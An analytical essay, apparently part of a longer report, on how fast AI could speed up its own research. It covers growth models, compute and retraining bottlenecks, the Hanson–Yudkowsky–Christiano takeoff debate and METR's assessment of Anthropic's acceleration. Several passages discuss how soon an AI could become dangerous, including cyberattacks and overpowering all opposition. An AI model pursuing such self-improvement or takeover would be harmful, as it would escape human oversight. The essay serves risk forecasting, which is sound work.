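The Forethought paper by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimates how far software could improve and forecasts how quickly it would do so. Their model starts when a company can replace each of its human researchers with 30 equally able AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. They assume that the company gets no more chips after that, and that nobody pauses the work to understand it, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks.

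Davidson and Houlden add computing power for experiments to the growth equation. Research input becomes L^α × C^(1−α), where C is that computing power and α (alpha) is the importance of thinking relative to experiments. Because C stays fixed while L grows, the loop is weaker than in the earlier equation, and progress accelerates only if λα is greater than β. Their median values are 0.6 for λ, 0.5 for α and 0.25 for β, which give an r of 0.3/0.25, or 1.2. With these values, the second doubling takes only about 3% less time than the first.

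They arrived at 1.2 by adjusting the estimate for image recognition in five steps.

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, tools and prompting bring further gains | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get ever larger hardware to find new methods for | 1.7 |
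| Some of the easier improvements are used up before AI takes over the research | 1.2 |

Most of these adjustments are rough, and the result is close to the threshold of 1. Leaving out the gain from fine-tuning, tools and prompting would bring it below 1. Davidson and Houlden allow for this uncertainty with a range from a third of the median to three times the median.

| Quantity | Low | Median | High |
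|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| r at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Room for improvement, in years of progress at recent rates | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| λα, which affects how quickly progress speeds up or slows down | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The initial speed-up is the factor by which software progress jumps when the AI researchers start work. In one survey, five human researchers' answers implied a factor of about 10. Their answers to separate questions about each source of speed-up implied 28. A calculation from the growth equation gave 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because less capable AI would already have sped up research by then and found some of the easy improvements.

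They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs. For each run, they drew a value for every quantity in the table and calculated one doubling after another, lowering r a little each time so that it would reach zero at the limit of what software can do. With the median values, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the limit, and progress slows from then on.

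Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. The table gives their unrounded results. For comparison, the last column shows a simpler calculation that assumes software keeps improving at its initial speed and leaves out r and the limits.

| Progress at recent rates | Time taken | Davidson and Houlden's model | At the initial speed throughout |
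|---|---|---|---|
| More than 3 years | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
| More than 10 years | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| More than 3 years | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| More than 10 years | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

In the simpler calculation, Davidson and Houlden assume that software has produced half of recent progress and extra chips the other half. With no new chips, software would have to improve at six times its recent pace to fit three years of progress into one. About 60% of their range for the initial speed-up lies above six, since they treat each doubling within the range as equally likely. The one-year forecasts are therefore almost the same as their guess about the initial speed-up. Acceleration matters much more over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for the whole chance of ten years' progress.

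Two variations on the model gave a similar chance of three years' progress in one year. In the first, the AI has to use some of its gains to shorten training runs so that training does not hold up progress. This changed the results very little. In the second, the speed-up builds over five years instead of arriving all at once. This version raised the chance of ten years' progress in one year to 32%, presumably because Davidson and Houlden also gave it a higher r and more room for improvement. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require either far more room for improvement than they expect or a major new approach to AI.

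One critic objected that the paper is more formal than its evidence justifies. It uses equations from economics and a Monte Carlo simulation, but many of the inputs are guesses. For instance, the critic saw no argument in the paper for why learning algorithms better than the brain's should bring a gain of 3 to 30 times rather than 300 or three million. Casual readers would probably think the forecast rested on much more evidence than it does. Another reader added that a calculation is only as accurate as its least accurate input, so an openly stated guess might be better.

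Davidson replied that the model is only four lines of code, and the paper is long because it tries to estimate each input in several ways. Writing the assumptions as mathematics shows what they imply and lets other people put in their own numbers. He agreed that the estimate of the limits was especially weak and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulation. When he raised the top of that range by six orders of magnitude, the chance of three years' progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose by about ten percentage points.

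Davidson is right that an explicit model is easier to criticise than a hunch, and the comparison in the table above was possible only because he and Houlden published their ranges. But the critic's point also applies to the headline figure. The 60% depends mainly on the initial speed-up, and much of the evidence for that is a survey of five people. The 60% is best read as an informed guess that the forecast speed-up is more likely than not.

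### Feedback before full automation

Davidson and Houlden's main model begins when AI can do all the research. Cunningham and colleagues study whether the partial automation of 2026 could already lead to self-sustaining acceleration, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in human labour or computing power. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, asks whether to expect capabilities to grow faster than they have over the past five years.

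Their model uses elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by 1%. Better software changes how hard further improvements are to find, and it also makes AI more capable, so AI contributes more to the search. Progress accelerates by itself if these two effects add up to more than 1, meaning that 1% better software speeds up discovery by more than 1%. In Jones's equation, the first effect is 1 − β, and the second is λ if AI does all the research. Their sum is greater than 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is the same condition as before, but this form also covers partial automation.

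Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether the condition holds using the ECI, Epoch AI's score for a model's capability.

1. They assume that software efficiency triples every year and that research effort does too. Each 1% of extra research effort therefore eventually brings 1% more efficiency, which amounts to an r of 1.
2. A model's ECI score rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (the mathematical constant e). They assume that better software has the same effect as more compute.
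3. The loop sustains itself if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research productivity.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The observed gain is about 9% a point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A gain of 9% a point, compounded over 16 points, comes to about that much. A gain of 15% a point would have made them about nine times as productive.

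Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and research as a whole speeds up less than the engineers' own tasks do. Both points suggest the true figure is below 9%. However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and they think the gain per point has been rising. They conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself but could start to in the near future.

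The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues took the tripling of efficiency from a 2024 study, but they also cite a 2026 estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the observed 9%. The threshold would be higher if research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, because each unit of effort would be achieving less. This is possible, as OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The calibration is therefore only weak evidence that the loop was not sustaining itself by mid-2026.

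Progress can still be fast below the threshold. It would slow down if companies stopped adding staff and chips, but they are still adding both. Cunningham and colleagues also describe two further loops that could push the total above 1. AI can find cheaper ways to run models, which provides more AI researchers for the same money, and more capable AI can earn revenue that companies spend on more chips. They expect the revenue loop to be slower. The loop from cheaper models may be weak at present, because when METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, the gains levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run.

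The model also needs to allow for tasks that only people can do, which hold up a project however many AIs are working on it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore splits r into two parts. One measures how much better software increases the amount of AI labour, and the other measures how quickly more capable AI takes over the tasks that still need people. An explosion requires both to be greater than 1. A company whose models became cheaper very quickly could still fail to set off an explosion if the models learned the remaining human tasks too slowly. A shortage of computing power for experiments could hold research back in a similar way, a possibility Whitfill and Wu (2025) investigate in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*

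### Narrow and broad capability

The equations so far treat capability as a single number. Cunningham and colleagues divide it into narrow capability, which helps AI improve algorithms, and broad capability, which makes AI useful in the rest of the economy. The self-improvement loop depends only on narrow capability. AI could therefore keep getting better at improving algorithms while improving much more slowly at other work. For broad capability to accelerate too, better algorithms must keep improving it about as much as they did before.

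Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming, mathematics, games and much of the work of improving algorithms. Judgement about which research is worth doing is harder to check. But the acceleration might not stay narrow. An AI that was only trying to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything.

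Even within AI research, uneven progress could produce a spurt instead of a lasting acceleration. Suppose a training process has two stages that each take ten hours, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that stage to zero, the whole process is only twice as fast, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other stage. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

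The time to danger therefore depends on which abilities make an AI dangerous. Cyberattacks resemble the work that a narrow acceleration would improve, because a program can check whether an attack succeeded. A narrow acceleration could also take a model past the thresholds for AI research. Overpowering all opposition would also require strategy, persuasion and control of physical resources, and an AI could become far better at improving algorithms without gaining much of these.

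## Checking what could slow self-improvement

In the growth equation, progress can accelerate as long as the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough. But research also needs chips for experiments, time to train each model, people for whatever AI can't do, and data from outside the computer. A shortage of any of these would slow self-improvement. The best estimates conflict, so it's unclear whether a shortage of computing power would add years to the time before AI becomes dangerous or barely affect it.

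### Computing power for experiments

AI companies test most ideas by training models with and without them, which takes chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has a thousandth as much computing power to experiment with. How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is 0, research needs researchers and chips in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so extra researchers without extra chips achieve nothing. If σ is between 0 and 1, extra researchers help, but only up to a ceiling, and if σ is 1 or more, there is no ceiling.

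The table shows how much research a company could do with more researchers and the same chips, compared with what it did before. It gives labour and computing power equal weight and leaves out the effect of duplicated work.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 1,000 times | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times the research | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.83 | 2.8 times | 10 times | 32 times |
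| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 266 times | No ceiling |

The row for 0.83 closely matches an example in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, where even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs makes software progress only about 30 times as fast. That is a weak limit because three years of progress would still fit into five or six weeks, while a limit of two times would be very strong.

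The formula also gives odd results if the starting point changes. If a company had the same chips but only one slow researcher, the formula would limit it to 32 times that person's pace, however many people it hired. A real company with thousands of staff presumably does better than that. So the limit depends on whether companies in 2026 are already short of chips or still short of researchers, which can't be determined from the formula.

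Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what companies bought. If chips and researchers replace each other easily, companies should use far more computing power per employee when it gets cheaper relative to wages. Using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, they estimated σ at 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.6% more computing power per employee when wages rose 1% relative to its price.

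As the leading models get larger, the experiments needed to improve them may have to get larger too. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured computing power by the number of experiments of nearly that size a company could run. They calculated this by dividing the company's research computing power by the amount it used for training. With this measure, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean fixed proportions.

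The results differ because the two prices moved in opposite directions relative to wages. Computing power became much cheaper, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which suggests that they were using it in place of labour. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive because models grew so quickly. Companies that spend a growing share of their money on experiments as the price rises probably can't replace them with labour.

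Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu lacked data on research computing power, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different split for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing power going to experiments and 10% to final training runs. An error in the assumed ratio would change the estimates of σ if the true ratio varied over the years, but not if it stayed constant.

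The condition for an intelligence explosion depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, r must be greater than 1, which is the usual condition. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight in research must be greater than 1, so with a weight of one-third, r would have to exceed 3. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, and in that case human researchers could have set one off without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

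Eth and Davidson reply that AI researchers would get more out of the same chips. They could find bugs before running an experiment, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one as soon as the result was clear. They could also work on prompting and tools, which need little computing power. Eth and Davidson add that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs. This doesn't help if experiments have to be nearly as large as the leading models. As Whitfill and Wu point out, better algorithms increase the effective size of both equally, so the company can run no more experiments than before.

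A better way around the shortage would be to predict the results of large experiments from small ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. If AI researchers could do this for most new ideas, they could test many more of them with the same number of chips.

### The length of training runs

In the earlier example, a training run took 72 days no matter how clever the researchers were. Eth and Davidson think developers could avoid much of this delay. Developers could improve existing models without a full training run, find ways to modify parts of a model directly, or use efficiency gains to shorten training. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Developers would have good reason to shorten training runs in a fast takeoff,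 because a model that took three months to train might be out of date before it was finished.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much retraining would still delay acceleration. Suppose that software has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. To make the whole cycle twice as fast, developers must also halve the training time, which takes one more doubling. Acceleration then requires six doublings instead of five, so it takes about 20% longer.

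The note also includes a simulation in which AI takes over research suddenly, while training runs are still long. The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good. Software can't actually improve without limit, so infinity stands in for whatever the real limit is.

| Doublings before research goes twice as fast | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
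|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are well over 20% because developers in the simulation have not shortened their training runs as research sped up. Forethought concludes that if training runs still take about three months when AI takes over research, an intelligence explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months, unless improvements that need no retraining are large.

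Both calculations assume that developers can divide training among enough chips to finish it faster. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cautions that some of the computation has to happen in sequence. If that part is large, retraining would cause a much longer delay.

### Work that AI cannot do

If people still do a share h of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

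1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If h is 10% and AI is 100 times as fast as people, the project goes 9.2 times as fast. Even a much faster AI couldn't raise that above tenfold, as in the ten-step project described earlier. This limit is not very reassuring, because at tenfold speed ten years of research would take one year. The limit also rises as AI learns to do more, reaching a hundredfold once only 1% of the work needs people.

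The true limit could be higher, because a company can partly make up for doing less of one task by doing more of another. For example, if people have little time to choose experiments, AI might run more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, includes this possibility. With unlimited AI labour, the ceiling on research output becomes

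h^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could do alone, where σ now measures how well research tasks replace each other. If they can't replace each other at all, σ is 0 and the ceiling for 10% is tenfold, as before. With the value that Tadepalli uses, 0.61, it is about 370-fold. Progress would speed up less than that because of duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, 370 times the research makes progress about 35 times as fast.

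Tadepalli also estimates whether this ceiling would rise fast enough to allow an explosion, using the growth of METR's time horizons to calculate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. Each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling by about 3.45 doublings (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), but raises the amount of AI labour that a fixed number of chips can supply by only 1.07 doublings (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion requires both figures to be above 1, and it occurred in 49% of the simulations. AI labour was the tighter limit in 80% of the simulations, so on these estimates a shortage of it is more likely than a shortage of people to prevent an explosion.

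However, METR's tests consist of software and research tasks that a computer can usually score, and progress on these may be weak evidence of an ability to decide which research is worth doing. In METR's experiment on training a small language model, the AI agents' gains levelled off, while human contributors could still increase speed by another 1% for roughly $2,500 of labour. Tadepalli's model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, so the 49% does not account for them.

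### Data and tests from outside the computer

A shortage of training data could also slow self-improvement, especially if most software progress has come from better data. Developers filter the text they take from the web and spend heavily on further material for later training. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering seems to be a one-time gain, but that AI could help produce more of the later material, such as programming problems that a computer can mark. They also cite a 2024 study which found that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. On this evidence, a general data shortage is unlikely to slow self-improvement, though they report almost no figures on what developers spend on data.

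Faster thinking helps much less when the AI has to wait for the physical world. Suppose an AI wants to develop a new biological process and needs 50 two-week rounds of laboratory work, each depending on the results of the last. The work would take almost two years even if the AI planned each round in a second. Better simulations might reduce the number of rounds, and the AI could run many experiments in parallel during each one, but the cells would still take just as long to grow. An AI could avoid most of these waits while practising cyberattacks on copies of software, but not while trying to overpower all opposition.

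### Algorithms that need larger computers

Software has improved while computers were getting larger, and some of the improvement may depend on that growth. By one estimate, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find out which improvements were responsible, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same level. Together, the improvements they tested reduced computation by a factor of less than ten, and they estimated from other research that the ones they did not test would reduce it by a further factor of less than ten. That leaves most of the 22,000-fold gain unexplained at small scale.

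Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design for language models, at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with the amount of training. By projecting this trend to the computers of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The move to early transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data contributed another factor of 3.7. Measured in doublings, these two changes make up 88% of the gain.

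If most progress comes from methods whose benefits grow with computing power, a self-improvement loop on a fixed number of chips would lose much of that progress. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab reached a similar view in an article for Epoch AI, reporting that the largest past advances had needed large amounts of computing power to develop and test. But the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, so their figures for 2023 depend on a long extrapolation. They also studied only the first stage of training, not later training or tools.

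Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms stop helping altogether once they advance beyond what the available computers can use. But researchers with a fixed number of chips might find methods suited to those chips. A self-improvement loop that started in 2026 would also begin on very large computers and keep every gain that already works on them.

A rough calculation shows how much a fixed supply of chips might slow self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues for yearly efficiency gains of 2.5 times at the largest scale and 1.5 times at small scale. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast, but the fixed supply of chips lowers the rate of progress from the first figure to the second. A thousandfold efficiency gain would then take about 20 months instead of nine.

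### Hanson, Yudkowsky and Christiano

In late 2008, long before anyone had figures like these, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how fast and how concentrated a takeoff would be on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky expected one AI to pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. He pointed out that fairly small changes separate human brains from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build rockets. He argued that an AI that could improve its own ability to improve itself might make several such leaps in a row, and the rest of the world would have no time to copy them.

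Hanson thought that progress comes from many small improvements, spread across firms that trade with and copy each other. He imagined a company called UberTool that claims its tools are so good at improving one another that it will soon take over most of the economy. Investors would be right to doubt this, because the company would have to outpace the combined innovation of everyone else. Hanson still expected very rapid growth once machines could replace people, with the world economy perhaps doubling every month or faster, but he expected many firms to share in it.

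Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, made the case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving itself, someone will build one that is mediocre at it, and that the mediocre one will already be useful enough to speed up research and the economy. In reply to the comparison with chimpanzees, he argued that evolution could easily leave large gains unused because it was not selecting animals for their ability to do science, whereas companies are trying hard to build useful AI and will take the gains as they find them. He counted a takeoff as gradual if world output doubled over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even a gradual takeoff would be fast by this test, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown.

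By 2026, Hanson's prediction about competition had held up well. Several developers are close to one another in capability, and open-weight models are not far behind. But he thought copies of human brains running on computers were more likely to lead to human-level machines than AI designed from scratch, and nobody has yet made such a copy. He also gave less weight than Yudkowsky did to general insights about how minds work. The evidence on this is mixed. One general design, the transformer, is behind much of the recent progress, as Yudkowsky might have expected, but it needed vast amounts of text and computing power to be of much use.

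Yudkowsky was right that AI would become able to do much of the work of improving AI. He also expected a single project to suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world, which has not happened so far, and developers needed far larger computers than he emphasised. But he expected the jump to come from an AI that could redesign itself, and no AI can yet do all the research needed to build its successor, so this doesn't refute him. He and Hanson disagreed least about the years before full automation.

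Christiano's argument has held up best in AI research, where mediocre help clearly came first and is gradually improving. His expectation that the economy would change dramatically before the most powerful AI arrived has less support. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. World output has not yet doubled within a four-year period or a one-year period, so his test remains unresolved.

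### Which brakes add weeks and which add years

Suppose that AI would reach a dangerous level after ten more years of progress at the recent pace. If a shortage of chips limits research to 32 times that pace, AI could still reach that level in under four months. If the limit is twice that pace, it would take five years. The estimates of σ are too poor to rule out either limit, so a shortage of computing power for experiments could delay the dangerous level by anything from a few weeks to several years.

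Retraining usually delays an intelligence explosion by months. In the middle row of results from Forethought's simulation, the delay is five months if the first training run takes 30 days and 11 months if it takes 100 days. The delay shrinks to weeks if developers have already made their training runs very short, or if AI can reach the dangerous level mainly through better tools and brief extra training.

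As long as people must do a tenth of the work themselves, ten years of progress takes a year or more, so their part adds at least several months. It would add several years only if AI kept failing at the last part of the job. Waiting for laboratories and factories could also add years, but only if the danger depends on them. An AI that needs only to write and test software would be delayed by days or weeks.

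Algorithms that need larger computers could cause the longest delay, because a developer would have to wait for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, so a tenfold increase takes about two years. That increase could take longer if opposition to data centres spreads. Local protests led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026. A single developer might increase its own computing power tenfold sooner by buying or renting a larger share of the existing chips.

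## Measuring how fast AI is speeding up AI research now

Theoretical estimates of the effect of these shortages range from weeks to years, so it helps to look at how fast a company that already uses AI heavily is progressing. The ideal measure would be the speed of progress with AI's help divided by the speed without it, but nobody can observe the second speed because no leading developer does the same research without AI. Researchers therefore use indirect measures, which give very different results. In 2026 Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code as they used to and later reported being 12 times as productive, while the company's models improved about twice as fast as before.

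### From code to research

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 each contributor merged eight times as much code a day into its software as in 2021–2024. Research did not get eight times faster, because researchers also choose experiments, interpret results and talk to each other. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to calculate how much faster the researchers had become, a factor he calls researcher uplift. An uplift of 2 means AI helps as much as if every researcher did everything twice as fast.

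In the simplest version of his calculation, a researcher who spent a share c of the working week on code before AI, and now produces M times as much of it, has an uplift of

U = M^c.

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, U is 8^0.5, or 2.83. This calculation assumes the elasticity of substitution σ between coding and other work is 1. Kwa also tried other values of σ.

| σ between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
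|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift barely changes with how easily code can replace other work. If other work holds researchers up, they have little use for more code and spend less time writing it, so if they still produce eight times as much, AI must have made coding extremely fast and freed much of their week. If code easily replaces other work, they spend nearly all their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce eight times as much. Kwa also assumed that AI helps only with code. If it also made the other work 1.3 times as fast, the uplift in the simplest version would be 3.22.

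The calculation depends much more on what the extra code is worth. AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI also tends to write more lines than a person would for the same purpose. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when allowed to use AI, although the trial was too small to measure this precisely. If the same is true at Anthropic, real output has risen 4.4-fold and the uplift is only about 1.8 to 2.1. People also now write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

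Kwa still thinks the uplift is probably above 2, and suggests 2.5. His colleague Nate Rush agreed that a twofold uplift was plausible but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Rush suggested that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold, which by the simplest formula would be an uplift of about 1.6. Longer code alone is unlikely to explain the whole rise, because output per person went from 2.5 times the old level to 5.8 and then 8 times over two quarters, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start. Anthropic could settle much of this by having reviewers judge samples of old and new code, and by recording how much time its researchers spend coding.

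To get from researcher uplift to the pace of research as a whole, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

With the same chips, an uplift of 2.83 would make progress 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. This may explain why Anthropic wrote in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, even if its researchers were already working more than twice as fast.

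### What staff report

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model in October estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The Indian Express reports that this was double the figure they gave for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. By Greenblatt's formula, a 12-fold productivity gain on the same chips would make progress almost four times as fast, well above METR's estimate for the company.

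People are bad at judging how much time AI saves them. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR (2026) reported that newer data suggested a real speed-up with later models, but by then the trial had become unreliable because some developers didn't want to work without AI and either refused to take part or kept certain work out of the study. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than in the raw results. This reluctance makes trials, the most direct way to measure AI's effect, much harder to use.

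Even an accurate report of time saved can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose AI makes a chart in ten minutes that would have taken a researcher a day. The researcher has saved a day only if the chart was worth a day's work, and most such charts would never have been made without AI. For this reason, in a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked separately about increases in speed and in the value of work. METR regards surveys as flawed but useful, because they are cheap and can cover questions that would be very hard to study otherwise.

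Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's view of the risk from automated research. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and thought the results were little evidence about overall risk. METR was consistent in also giving little weight to the October polls, even though they pointed towards danger and Anthropic had used the February survey for reassurance.

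### Research that AI leads

Anthropic's automation index tracks the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so errors in what they count as leading could affect the result, particularly if newer models rate work differently.

The index also does not directly measure speed. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work overall would go only 1.35 times as fast. Most of any larger speed-up would have to come from the 74% that people still lead with AI assistance.

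In a post that Zvi quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection is weakly supported because it uses only half a year of data. Staff also have good reason to hand over the easiest tasks first, which would make Claude's share of the work grow more slowly later on, though more capable models could offset that.

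Tests on open-ended research give some idea of what remains to be automated. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors reviewed the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases are a small sample, and the reviewers may have been stricter because they had answered the questions themselves. But the results are consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that its own speed-up was concentrated in engineering, with much less in research judgement.

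In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam found no acceleration at OpenAI, reading the company's results on real research tasks as flat. This counts against the idea that every leading developer is speeding up in the same way. It is weaker evidence about the overall pace of research, because a model can succeed at the same share of difficult tasks as its predecessor and still save people more time on ordinary ones. GPT-6 Astra also did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at fixing bugs from OpenAI's own experiments.

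### METR's study of Anthropic

An outside group can avoid many of these problems by measuring what the research produces. The most detailed study so far to do this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 of Anthropic's staff and examined internal data on training, computing power, headcount, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

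In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. In a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but he thought that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give others a roadmap. METR acknowledges that the public has to trust METR's judgement more than it should on a question this important.

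METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. Most staff on the project held this view, but the team disagreed and remained very uncertain.

The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. Its central estimate is that they rose about twice as fast afterward.

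| Estimate | Growth since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, across other reasonable ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR's main estimate is higher than Anthropic's because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. At the time of that jump, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* listed several possible explanations other than AI speeding up research. Anthropic had been behind on the index and might have caught up, or it might have used an unusual amount of computing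 power on one very large model. Mythos cost users about five times as much, which suggested that it was about five times the size. A one-off increase like that cannot easily explain why several later models also stayed above the old trend.

The figure of 1.4 is harder to dismiss. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations that METR considered. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would account for part of the acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure would understate its progress. The published evidence isn't enough to choose between these explanations. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, so a return to a normal pace would look like an acceleration.

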